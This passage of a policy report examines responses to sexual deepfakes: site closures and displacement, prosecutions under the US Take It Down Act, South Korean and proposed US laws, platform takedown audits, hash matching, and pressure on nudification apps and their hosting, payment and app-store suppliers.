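A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months. The rank comes from a placebo test, in which the researchers treated each ordinary section in turn as the affected one and measured how far it differed from its own estimate. The fakes section on Website A differed from its estimate by more than any of the 26 others did. If the event had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 27 chance of this happening.

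The changes in "Fakes" and "Celebrities" on Website B were not statistically significant. The rise on 4chan is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the test ranked only ten sections. The lowest p-value it could produce was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the rise.

If posting would otherwise have stayed level, the average differences amount to rises of roughly 60 per cent on Website A, 40 per cent on the 4chan board and 12 per cent in Website B's AI category.

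### Did the vote and the closure cause the rise?

The study treats the vote and the closure as a single event because they came a week apart, so it cannot show what either did alone, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge. If the law deterred some posters while the closure sent others looking for another site, the two would push the numbers in opposite directions, and the study would measure only the net change.

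On Website A, posts began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, before MrDeepFakes closed and before the House voted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were following the bill's progress and moved in advance, or that they were reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks from illegal content by 16 March. When the researchers reran the analysis with 16 March as the event date, the average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week. They take this as evidence that the rise is real, whatever its exact starting point.

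That reply shows that something lasting happened on Website A in the spring, but not that the closure caused it. The new date also fits much better. The measure of how sharply the section broke from its estimate rose from 79 to 635, partly because the early rise no longer worsens the match before the event. People may have anticipated the closure, but there is no evidence that anyone outside MrDeepFakes knew in March that it would close.

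An outage also complicates the timing on 4chan. An incident took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, and it came back three days before the vote. People who had waited nearly two weeks to ask for a fake may have returned in greater numbers than users of the comparison sections, such as those for cartoons. The method assumes no major disruption to those sections, but the outage affected them all. A backlog of requests should clear within weeks, though, and the researchers found prolonged growth.

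Better and cheaper tools are a more serious alternative explanation. The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so a new image generator would increase posts in the fakes section without affecting the estimate. The placebo tests cannot rule this out, because the fakes section would rank first whether a law or a new generator had caused its growth. However, Website A's fakes section had been lagging behind its estimate in late 2024, so tools would have had to improve rather suddenly in the spring to explain the growth. On Website B, new contributors to the AI category increased straight after the event, but posts fell slightly until mid-June and then climbed sharply for a month, long after the closure.

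The AI category on Website B is also a poor measure of targeted fakes, since it includes pictures of invented people. If former MrDeepFakes members had moved there in large numbers, the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories should have grown, but they did not. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that users choose the labels and may have started avoiding those two.

The researchers argue that the size and persistence of the increases support a causal effect of the regulatory pressure and the closure, but accept that they can't fully rule out other causes. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that posting of sexual fakes on these sites did not fall in the five months after Congress voted to make it a crime.

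### Moving house or growing

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure mainly moved activity to other sites, though there was also clear net growth. They inferred the move from the timing, because they counted posts and did not follow individuals from one site to another.

Their own figures suggest that displacement cannot explain the whole increase on Website A. By late 2023, MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, an average of roughly 160 posts a week. The estimated increase on Website A is 737 posts a week. Website A also had 111 extra newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or about 2,560 in total, compared with the 1,880 on MrDeepFakes. That total may count some people twice, if they stopped posting for two months and returned. MrDeepFakes had probably gained contributors by 2025, and some of its many silent viewers may have begun posting once they moved.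 Its posts were also mostly videos, which take more work than pictures. Even so, much of the increase on Website A probably came from people who had never contributed to MrDeepFakes.

The evidence for net growth also has a weakness. The researchers note that each of the three sites saw more activity in a year than MrDeepFakes had in its lifetime, but this shows only that the sites are large. Measuring the whole trade would require figures for the posts lost with MrDeepFakes and for forums and private chat groups outside the study, which may have grown or shrunk.

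Growth on other sites can hide the effect of a successful closure. Suppose better tools would have added 700 posts a week to Website A anyway, and 37 of MrDeepFakes' 160 weekly posts moved there while the rest vanished. Website A would gain 737 posts a week, even though the closure removed 123 posts a week from the internet. The study's data fit both this case and one in which every post moved.

Closing a hub also removes resources that post counts don't measure. MrDeepFakes had a way to establish which sellers could be trusted, a library of prepared faces and people who taught beginners. Members could rebuild these elsewhere, as they did after Reddit's ban in 2018, but rebuilding takes effort. The loss matters most for elaborate commissioned videos and very little for a boy with a nudification app, who never needed the forum.

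Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with a study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith of two American sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018, shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased significantly on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law. The same could happen with fakes, since Website A's hosting and registration records point to Belize. But other studies they review found that some bans reduced activity and abuse on the site that imposed them, so displacement is not inevitable.

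The data end in September 2025. By then nobody had gone to prison under the Act, the government had seized no websites under it, and its requirement that platforms remove content would not take effect for another eight months. The study therefore measures how people reacted to the law's passage rather than to its enforcement.

### Prosecutions under the Act

The first conviction came on 7 April 2026, when James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent one woman's colleagues a fake video of her having sex with her father, and threatened to circulate fakes of the women unless their mothers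 sent him nude photos. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone.

In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years, Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The headline makes the Act sound much more severe than it is. Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years under the Act, so at least 13 of the 15 must come from his other crimes. As a criminal law, the Act also cannot apply to anything he published before it took effect, which was only a few weeks before his federal arrest.

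Police had caught Strahler well before that. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how officers in an Ohio suburb questioned him two days after a former girlfriend complained, and he admitted sending the messages. A court ordered him to stay away from her. Three months later he was sending the images to one of her colleagues, and he continued after another police warning. Finding him was easy because he was harassing women he had dated. The police warnings and the court order did not stop him, but a federal felony charge eventually did.

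By 19 July 2026, Beck had found two other defendants, whom prosecutors in New York had charged that May. Their targets included celebrities, elected officials and people the men knew, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. One, a 51-year-old from New Jersey, allegedly posted fakes of famous women on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by matching his profile picture to his driver's licence records. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums of fakes, some made from yearbook photos, showing at least 50 women. Neither case had reached a verdict when Beck wrote.

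### Seizing the address

In June 2026 the government also used the Act's confiscation power to seize two web domains that had published sexual fakes of famous women. Prosecutors called this the first seizure of its kind under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Italian police had discovered the sites and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a man in Nice and accused him of helping to run one of them. French investigators reportedly counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, more than three times as many people as researchers had identified on MrDeepFakes. One site described its contents as retouched photographs, so some may not have been made with AI.

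In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced a seizure of more sites, though these depicted only about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). In October, federal prosecutors used the same approach against two domains selling stolen intimate images, most or all of them real, and French police arrested the suspected administrator (Justice Department, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026).

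Taking over a domain sends visitors to a police notice but leaves the operator's files where they were. Someone with a copy of the site can buy a new domain name and reopen it there, and the Manhattan prosecutors say they will watch for this. Website A already uses several addresses and registration companies, so losing one address would probably do it little harm. Visitors with an old bookmark would have to find the new address, a small nuisance that may put off people who were only mildly interested. An arrest does the operator more harm, and the June and October operations each included one.

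### Has the risk of being caught risen?

Americans who publish sexual fakes still face a very small chance of federal prosecution under this law. Website A's fakes section alone had 10,941 contributors during the study, and three defendants out of that number would be about one in 3,600. This is only a rough guide, because many contributors live in other countries, many American publishers use other sites, and the three men did not necessarily post on Website A. It also leaves out prosecutions under state law. Nearly every state had passed some law on deepfakes before Congress acted, though Ohio still has none that deals with them specifically.

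A small chance of prison could still be a strong deterrent in theory. If somebody would pay $36,000 to avoid a conviction, a one in 3,600 chance of being convicted amounts to an expected penalty of $10. That would stop 550 of the 600 hypothetical makers who would make a free fake, provided they wanted to publish it. But they would have to know the law and believe the odds, and most people have probably heard of neither the Act nor anyone convicted under it. Someone who keeps the fake private runs no risk under the Act.

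The early cases also show that investigators are likely to find people who are prolific or persistent and leave a trail, as all three defendants did. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about more isolated makers, such as classmates and former boyfriends. They may often be easier to identify than an anonymous uploader, but a single fake of a private person seldom attracts a federal investigation, so the outcome depends on whether local police take the target's complaint seriously.

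### South Korea's broader law

South Korea has gone further than the United States. After news of the Telegram chat rooms broke in 2024, women protested in Seoul against lenient courts and inactive police. According to *My body is not your Porn*, they demanded punishment for "creators, distributors, and viewers alike". In September 2024 the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or knowingly watch sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven and stopped requiring prosecutors to prove that the maker meant to distribute them.

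This law, unlike the American one, covers people who make fakes privately. They are also the hardest to catch, though in a group chat every member is a potential witness. Making it a crime to watch the fakes could hinder the police if members fear that reporting the group would mean admitting an offence themselves.

The available figures cannot show whether the law has made punishment more certain. The legal website Humanoid Liability reports more than 800 police cases by late 2024, up from 156 in 2021, with teenagers making up most of the offenders and targets. These second-hand figures count cases rather than arrests or convictions, and they end just as the new law arrived. The increase probably reflects a mix of more fakes, more complaints after the scandal and more active police.

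The ban on possession would be harder to copy in the United States. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel found that the Constitution protects possessing AI-made child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The ruling does not settle whether Congress could ban possessing fakes of real people, because those harm someone who exists, but such a ban would certainly face a legal challenge.

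### Letting targets sue

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill before Congress, would let the target herself sue the maker. A 2022 federal law already lets people sue over the publication of their real intimate images, but it is unclear whether it covers forgeries. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) explains that a target could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual fake of her without consent, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The bill would therefore cover buyers of commissioned fakes as well as sellers. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

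The bill would set damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault, and give the target at least ten years to sue. A maker with a one in 150,000 chance of losing a $150,000 case would face an expected penalty of $1, the amount that halved the number of makers in the hypothetical thousand. But a teenager with no savings cannot pay $150,000 and may not fear owing it. A target also has to find out who made the fake, pay for a lawyer until she wins and relive the abuse in court, although the bill would let her use a pseudonym.

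The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by late November. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before it adjourns in December.

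## Getting images taken down

Prosecuting or suing the maker of a fake can take years, and the picture may stay online the whole time. The target normally has to ask whoever runs the site to remove it. Until May 2026, no US federal law required a website to remove an adult's intimate image unless the person asking could claim that it infringed her copyright.

### Fifty pictures on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, compared two ways of asking X to remove a picture. They used AI to make five nude pictures of fictional women, and checked with face-recognition and image-search tools that the faces matched no real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers waited at least ten days to see whether X would act on its own. Then, posing as the women in the pictures, they reported the posts from five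 accounts as non-consensual nudity and those from the other five as copyright infringement.

X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity during the three weeks the researchers monitored them. X temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright. It took no action against the other five, although its rules called for permanently suspending anyone who first posts such an image.

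Both groups contained the same five pictures, so X deleted a picture from one account after somebody claimed to own it, and left the identical picture up on another account after a report that the woman in it had not consented.

The sample is small, and X seemed to handle reports in batches, so the 25 posts in each group were not 25 independent tests. But if X had acted on five of the ten accounts at random, the chance that it would pick exactly the five reported for copyright would be 1 in 252. A bigger limitation is that the posts averaged only eight views. X might have responded faster to a picture that was spreading quickly or that showed somebody well known. The audit also covers only one company in 2024, before the law changed.

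### Why copyright reports worked

American websites generally have no legal responsibility for what their users post, because a 1996 provision known as Section 230 protects them. The protection does not extend to copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a site that promptly removes material after a valid notice is safe from a claim for damages, and a site that ignores the notice may not be. For X, ignoring a copyright notice carried an expected penalty, whereas ignoring a report of non-consensual nudity cost nothing. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li says in Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

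The audit does not prove this explanation, because the two kinds of report differed in other ways. The copyright reports were more detailed because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version. Consent is also harder to judge than ownership on a site that allows consensual nudity. These differences could explain slow decisions or some refusals, but they hardly explain why X left all 25 posts up for three weeks.

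Few targets of fakes can use copyright law to get them taken down. Copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it, so a woman may own her selfies but not the pictures that a former partner or a school photographer took of her. She did not make the fake either, and the body in it may come from a video that somebody else owns or from no particular photo. If the fake reuses one of her selfies, she may have a claim to that part, but the law on copyright and AI images is unsettled.

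A copyright notice also requires the target to give her full name and street address. X forwards these to the person who posted the picture, so a harasser who is a stranger would learn where she lives.

### Copyright notices on other sites

In *A Law of One's Own*, the same team (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected copyright notices about intimate images from Lumen, a database of removal requests at Harvard, and checked every day whether the reported pages still worked. Only 4 per cent of the pages disappeared within 48 hours, and almost 53 per cent still worked after 61 days. Google Search took a median of 11.7 days to drop a reported page from its results, though it eventually dropped nearly all of them.

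The 4 per cent figure does not show how often websites comply with the notices they receive, because the researchers could not see whether or when anybody had contacted the host. Lumen gets its notices mainly from large companies such as Google, which people ask to hide a page that another site hosts. Many people ask Google only after the host has refused, and a page that its host removed straight away would seldom reach the database. The study is therefore weighted towards the sites least likely to remove images. The figures for Google are more reliable, because Google is known to have received those requests.

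The study also provides little evidence about fakes. Of the 1,564 notices the researchers analysed, 1,514 concerned commercial material, such as videos that performers sell to subscribers. Only 50 concerned private images, and the researchers did not count how many of those were fakes.

Even so, the contrast with X is plausible. X is a large company that an American copyright owner can sue. The sites that appeared most often in notices about private images were small, and many hosts are outside the United States. A legal duty puts little pressure on a website that has no money or staff within the court's reach.

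### The 48-hour duty

The Take It Down Act, whose criminal provisions the previous section describes, created a removal duty that does not depend on copyright. Under U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

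1. the signature, which can be electronic, of the person depicted or of somebody she has authorised
2. enough information for the platform to find the image
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual
4. contact details.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. In the same period, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) cites this duty as an example of the Act's remaining uncertainties.

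The requirement on copies could greatly reduce the number of reports needed. Before the main audit, Li and colleagues found that a copyright report on one post did not lead X to remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. In the main audit, they filed a separate report for each of the 50 posts, which showed only five different pictures. If a platform finds every copy, five reports should be enough.

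The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' own posts, messages or videos, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not cover email, internet access providers or sites that mainly publish their own material. Unlike the criminal provisions, it does not require proof that the person who posted the image meant or caused harm.

Many targeted fakes still fall outside the removal duty. The Act's definition of an intimate image does not cover the pictures of women in bikinis that users often requested from Grok, a forged recording of a head teacher, or a staged death threat. Targets of those fakes still depend on the platform's own rules, and X's nudity policy achieved nothing in three weeks. It is also unclear whether the duty covers obvious fakes. The Act defines a "digital forgery" as one that a reasonable person could not distinguish from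 a real picture, but the removal duty refers only to intimate images in general.

The 48 hours also start when the platform receives the request, not when the picture goes up. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. A target who discovers a fake after a day and reports it at once could wait until the third day for its removal, and by then most of the people who will ever see it may have already seen it. Prompt removal still helps keep the fake from people who look her up later, such as employers.

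### Forms, warnings and no known case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Targets cannot sue a platform under it. A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to FTC guidance for businesses.

A penalty of that size can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose a moderator earning $20 an hour takes 15 minutes to check a request, which costs the platform $5. Ignoring the request saves $5 but risks $53,088, so it pays only if the chance of a penalty is below about one in 10,600. A platform that expects no enforcement has the same incentive as it did before the Act.

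The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, before the duty began. When it began, the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that had not acted. A day later, the FTC (2026) warned 12 nudification services that they appeared to be breaking the law by offering no way to request removal. A removal request would help a target only if her picture was still on the service's own site. It would not remove a copy that a customer had saved and sent to her classmates.

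Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found some way to report synthetic NCII on every one except Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find or to use:

- Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, although the FTC advises platforms to make reporting easy for people without one.
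- Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes.
- Tumblr's form mentioned non-consensual intimate images but not synthetic ones.
- Advertisements for paid removal services can push the free forms down in search results, according to a student's review that Indicator cites.

Indicator tested whether the forms existed, but not whether submitting one got a picture removed. Nobody appears to have repeated the X audit since the duty began, so it is unknown how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit.

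There has been little public enforcement. In Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates said that strong implementation would require taking companies to court. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any platform by early December 2026, though it may be investigating complaints in private. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, asks people to complain if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from the campaign group NCOSE, answers "YES!" to the question of whether anyone is enforcing the Act, but the first evidence it offers is the seizure of web domains under the criminal provisions.

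### The incentive to remove everything

Critics of the duty fear that platforms will remove too much. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that the Act gives platforms only 48 hours to remove a picture and protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. It sets no penalty for a dishonest request and gives the person whose picture disappears no right of appeal. Copyright law does let that person dispute a notice and makes people who knowingly file false notices liable for damages.

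The costs support this argument. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, 20 of which are false. Checking them all at $5 each costs $5,000. Deleting every picture unchecked takes a moderator 30 seconds per request and costs about $167. By checking, the platform would spend about $240 extra for each lawful picture it saved and gain nothing. It would also risk a penalty each time a moderator wrongly rejected a real request.

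The X audit is also evidence of how easily a false report can succeed. The researchers filed their copyright notices in the names of five invented women at randomly generated addresses, and X accepted all 25. Someone who wants to silence another person could do the same. Pfefferkorn worries most about sex workers who publish their own pictures, transgender people, and political speech that the government dislikes. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Pfefferkorn also told Indicator that she expected the government to go easier on platforms close to it, particularly X.

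Nobody has measured how many takedown requests are false. Leaving up a real target's picture for weeks usually does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful one for a few days. That justifies removing pictures first, but not leaving out an appeal, which would let a sex worker get her own pictures back without slowing other removals.

### Recognising copies

Platforms that use hash matching compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each image. A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark in an image, so a smaller or slightly blurrier copy has nearly the same code.

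StopNCII, a free service for adults run by a British charity, lets a target warn several companies about a picture at once. She chooses the picture on her own phone or computer, which calculates a hash and sends only the hash to StopNCII, so no stranger has to look at the picture. StopNCII shares the hash with participating companies, which compare it with pictures on their own services. When one matches, they check it against their rules and can remove it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for minors, called Take It Down, like the Act. The FTC advises platforms to send both services the hashes of pictures they have already removed.

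The target needs a copy of the fake to do this, so the service cannot help someone who has only heard that one exists. It also works only at companies that take part, and Li and colleagues point out that some edited copies go undetected.

A newly generated fake is a more basic problem. The example below uses invented hashes of eight digits, although real ones are much longer.

| Picture | Hash | Digits that differ from the reported fake |
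|---|---|---|
| The reported fake | 10110100 | 0 |
| A smaller copy of it | 10110110 | 1 |
| A new fake of the same woman | 01110001 | 4 |

If a platform allows one differing digit in a match, it catches the copy but misses the new fake. The hash records the whole picture, and the new fake shows the same face in a different pose and against a different background. Allowing four differing digits would catch the new fake, but it would also match about 64 per cent of unrelated pictures, because two unrelated hashes agree on roughly half their digits by chance.

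A platform could search for the woman's face instead. The search would also find her holiday photos and news pictures of her, so somebody would have to sort the results. The platform would also have to store the face data of people who have suffered sexual abuse.

Hash matching, which finds copies of a reported image, saves less work when fakes are cheaper. Suppose a harasser has $100, wants to post 100 pictures of one woman, and makes as many of them different as he can afford. Suppose also that platforms find every copy of a picture after one report. If a fake costs $100, he posts 100 copies of one picture, and one report is enough to find them all. If a fake costs $1, all 100 pictures are different, and each needs its own report.

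| Price of a fake | Different fakes among the 100 posts | Reports the target must make | Reports that hash matching saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $87.50 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| $20 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| $1 or less | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At the average price on MrDeepFakes, hash matching saves the target nearly all the work of getting images taken down. At the price of a nudification website, it saves them none of that work if the harasser makes a new image for every post. Many harassers will instead make one or two pictures and post them repeatedly, and strangers will copy whatever they find. Hash matching remains valuable against those copies and against the large collections that sites take from one another. It also works better for real intimate images, because a harasser has only a limited number of them.

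### What platforms publish

The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how fast they act, though these figures could show whether the duty is working. In Techdirt, Pfefferkorn asks for the number of notices, the share that platforms accept, the average time to removal, and the number of pictures restored. She thought reports for the first half of 2026 might come too soon to include these figures, but considered the end of the year a reasonable deadline.

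Companies can already count removals in detail. Between January and June 2026, Microsoft received copyright requests covering 254.7 million web addresses in its Bing search results, or about 1.4 million a day, and accepted 99.71 per cent of them. The acceptance rate is bound to be high because Microsoft counted only requests that met the legal requirements, but the volume shows that a company can process removals on this scale when copyright owners demand it.

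Figures on intimate images are harder to find and interpret. Meta now publishes reports every six months, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contain enforcement data for the second half of 2025, before the removal duty took effect. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months before the deadline, but the claim cannot be checked against these figures.

Large platforms often report a "proactive rate", the share of the material they acted on that they found before a user reported it. The rate excludes abuse they never acted on, so it can be high even when they miss most of it. If users post 1,000 fakes, software finds 90, users report another 10 and the platform removes all 100, the proactive rate is 90 per cent while 900 fakes remain online.

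Median response times can mislead in the same way. Automattic's *Government Information Requests* gives Tumblr's median response time, in hours, to EU governments, but one period had only eight requests, none from targets. A median also depends on which reports the company counts. X ignored half of the audit reports, but it could have published a median of about 22 hours by counting only the ones it acted on.

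The European Union's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is investigating X, requires online platforms to explain each removal to the user who posted the material and to send the explanation to a public database. The explanations include whether the platform used automated tools. A platform that ignores a report has no removal to explain, so the 25 reports that X ignored would not appear in the database. The database therefore cannot show how many fakes platforms leave up.

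Platforms also struggle to count synthetic images separately. Reddit, for instance, handles "fake or lookalike pornography" in the same reporting process as real intimate images, so an accurate count would require moderators to record which pictures were fake. Moderators often cannot tell, and the Act treats both kinds alike. A rise in reported intimate images could therefore come from cheaper fakes, more sharing of real pictures, or a reporting form that is easier to find.

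### The time it takes to make and report ten fakes

Even when a platform fully obeys the law, the target still has to do the searching, reporting and checking. Writing in Hindi, Li argues that policy should address this burden next.

No study has timed a maker and a target side by side, so the comparison below rests on assumptions. It assumes that the maker uses an automated service and spends five minutes finding a photo and opening the service, one minute on each fake and one minute on each post. The target spends ten minutes finding and recording each fake, ten minutes on the removal form, and five minutes checking two days later. It also assumes that platforms remove every identical copy on their own site after one report but do not share hashes with each other.

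| What the maker does | Maker's time | Target's time |
|---|---|---|
| Posts one fake ten times on one platform | 16 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Posts ten different fakes once each on one platform | 25 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Posts ten different fakes on each of three platforms | 45 minutes | 12 hours 30 minutes |

In the first case, the maker and the target spend similar amounts of time, mainly because of the duty to remove copies. In the second, the target spends ten times as long as the maker. Each extra fake takes the maker two minutes and the target 25.

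Better takedown systems would narrow the gap between the target's time and the maker's. If the three platforms shared hashes, the target's time in the last case would fall from 12 hours 30 minutes to 4 hours 10 minutes. In 2024, X's form let people report several web addresses at once, and a single form for ten fakes on one platform would cut her time further, to 2 hours 40 minutes. She would still spend more than six times as long as the maker, because she has to find each picture and check that it has been removed.

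The target can also authorise someone else to file the requests, and Pfefferkorn expects a growing industry of companies that do so. Software that searches for new pictures and fills in the forms could reduce the target's work, just as image generators reduced the work of making the pictures. It could not find pictures in private chats, though, and the target would have to keep paying a company to search for as long as the harasser might continue, while the harasser spends almost nothing.

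## Cutting off nudification services and banning the tools

Removing pictures one by one does not shut down the tool that made them. Authorities and campaigners therefore also try to stop nudification services, by pressing other companies to refuse to work with them or by banning the tools. Higher computing prices would barely affect an operator who makes an image for less than a cent, but the operator still depends on other companies to attract customers, take payments and stay online.

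### What an operator needs from other companies

In an invented example, a site gets 100,000 visits a month, one in 100 leads to a $16 subscription, and monthly revenue is $16,000. If search engines stop listing the site and it loses a quarter of its visits, revenue falls to $12,000. If a payment company drops it instead and a third of the buyers give up, revenue falls to about $10,700. If both happen, revenue falls to $8,000. An operator who spends $10,000 a month on staff and advertising would still make a profit after either measure alone but would lose money after both.

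*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies that help people make and spread synthetic NCII. It sorts them into 11 kinds with five roles.

| Role | Kinds of technology |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the websites and apps that put a simple interface on the models |
| Distribution | Social networks, messaging apps and other places where people post the images |
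| Discovery | Communities of makers, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites where developers share code and models, and critical service providers |
| Payment | Payment processors |

Laws and campaigns usually target one of these kinds at a time. Ding and colleagues argue that, as a result, a new site or app replaces each one that disappears. Vague wording makes the problem worse. Several American states have made it a crime to create sexual fakes, but their laws don't make clear whether the creator is the person who uploads the photo, the company that runs the website or the developer of the model.

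The map shows which suppliers a service depends on, but not how much losing each one would hurt the service. Ding and colleagues leave that to later research, and researchers have so far measured the effects of very few of these interventions.

### Hosting and web addresses

The 181 websites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed in 2026 share a small number of suppliers. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attacks, served 104 of them (about 58 per cent). Another 28 used the hosting company Vercel, so the two companies together served nearly three-quarters of the sample. The operators of 65 sites (36 per cent) bought their web addresses through the registrar Namecheap. The institute says there is no suggestion that these companies know about their role.

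Indicator's earlier review of 85 nudification sites, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found a similar pattern. Amazon or Cloudflare seemed to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

A few providers could therefore disrupt many sites at once by refusing to serve them, but how long the disruption lasts depends on what the operator loses. An operator who changes delivery networks can keep the same web address, and customers may notice nothing. Losing the address should do more damage, because more than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites were direct and old bookmarks would stop working. Registrars may have more power over these sites than delivery networks do, even though delivery networks serve more of them.

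Operators can also move quickly, because most of the sites run on standard software. If a move takes the invented $16,000-a-month site offline for two days, the operator loses about $1,070 in sales. That is a nuisance once a year, but every week it would cost about $4,600 a month, more than a quarter of the site's income. The institute likewise concludes that one-off requests would achieve little and that suppliers would have to act together and keep at it.

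A supplier that cuts off a nudification service may not recognise the owner when he comes back. Registration records did not show who owned 144 of the 181 sites. The institute could identify only 14 companies behind the sample, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest services was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law.

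### App stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudification apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make sexualised images of women without their consent, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). The companies then deleted most of them.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores in March 2026, using words that promoters of such apps commonly use, and still found many apps. In June the same searches returned none. The institute takes this as a sign that both stores had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people. This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons available for any measure in this section.

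However, it measured only search results, and a store can block a search term without removing the apps. In October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) described a broader test. Researchers set up two accounts with each company for an invented 13-year-old boy and switched on parental controls for one of the two. They searched for 14 terms and tried the first 15 apps from each search, using AI-generated photos of women who do not exist.

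Both stores blocked four of the 14 terms, and Apple blocked one more. The remaining searches led every account to dozens of apps that could undress people or put them in pornographic videos, 135 in total. Parental controls made no difference, partly because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. Both companies also showed the accounts ads for nudification apps. Blocking obvious search terms probably deters some people with only a mild interest in getting a fake, but it did little to stop the test accounts from finding the apps.

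Removing an app from a store also leaves the copies already on people's phones. The researchers found that apps Apple and Google had removed still worked on the test phones.

Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, the company changed its rules. They now expressly prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and are stricter about hidden features. Apple says it removes developers who add such functions after review. Sherman (2026) points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the old rules already covered these apps. Sherman campaigns for action against the two companies, but the criticism is fair, since a clearer rule helps only if Apple finds the apps that break it.

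A Wired report two weeks later showed how hard that can be. More than 400 linked apps and web domains posed as everyday tools, such as language tutors and workout coaches, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026). They showed a generator of sexual fakes only under certain conditions, so a reviewer could see an innocent app while a customer saw the generator. Researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, according to Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026). Apple removed 19 apps, AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports.

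A check before approval cannot catch an app that behaves differently afterwards. App stores would have to keep testing apps after approval, using accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

### What the $3.9 billion counts

The October investigation reported that the 135 apps had taken in $3.9 billion, and campaigners now cite that figure to show how much money nudification makes. The group's earlier investigations reported much smaller figures. The January figures come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's summary, and the next ones come from *Dangerous by Design*, a follow-up report by the Tech Transparency Project.

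| Investigation | Apps | Downloads | Revenue | Revenue per download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
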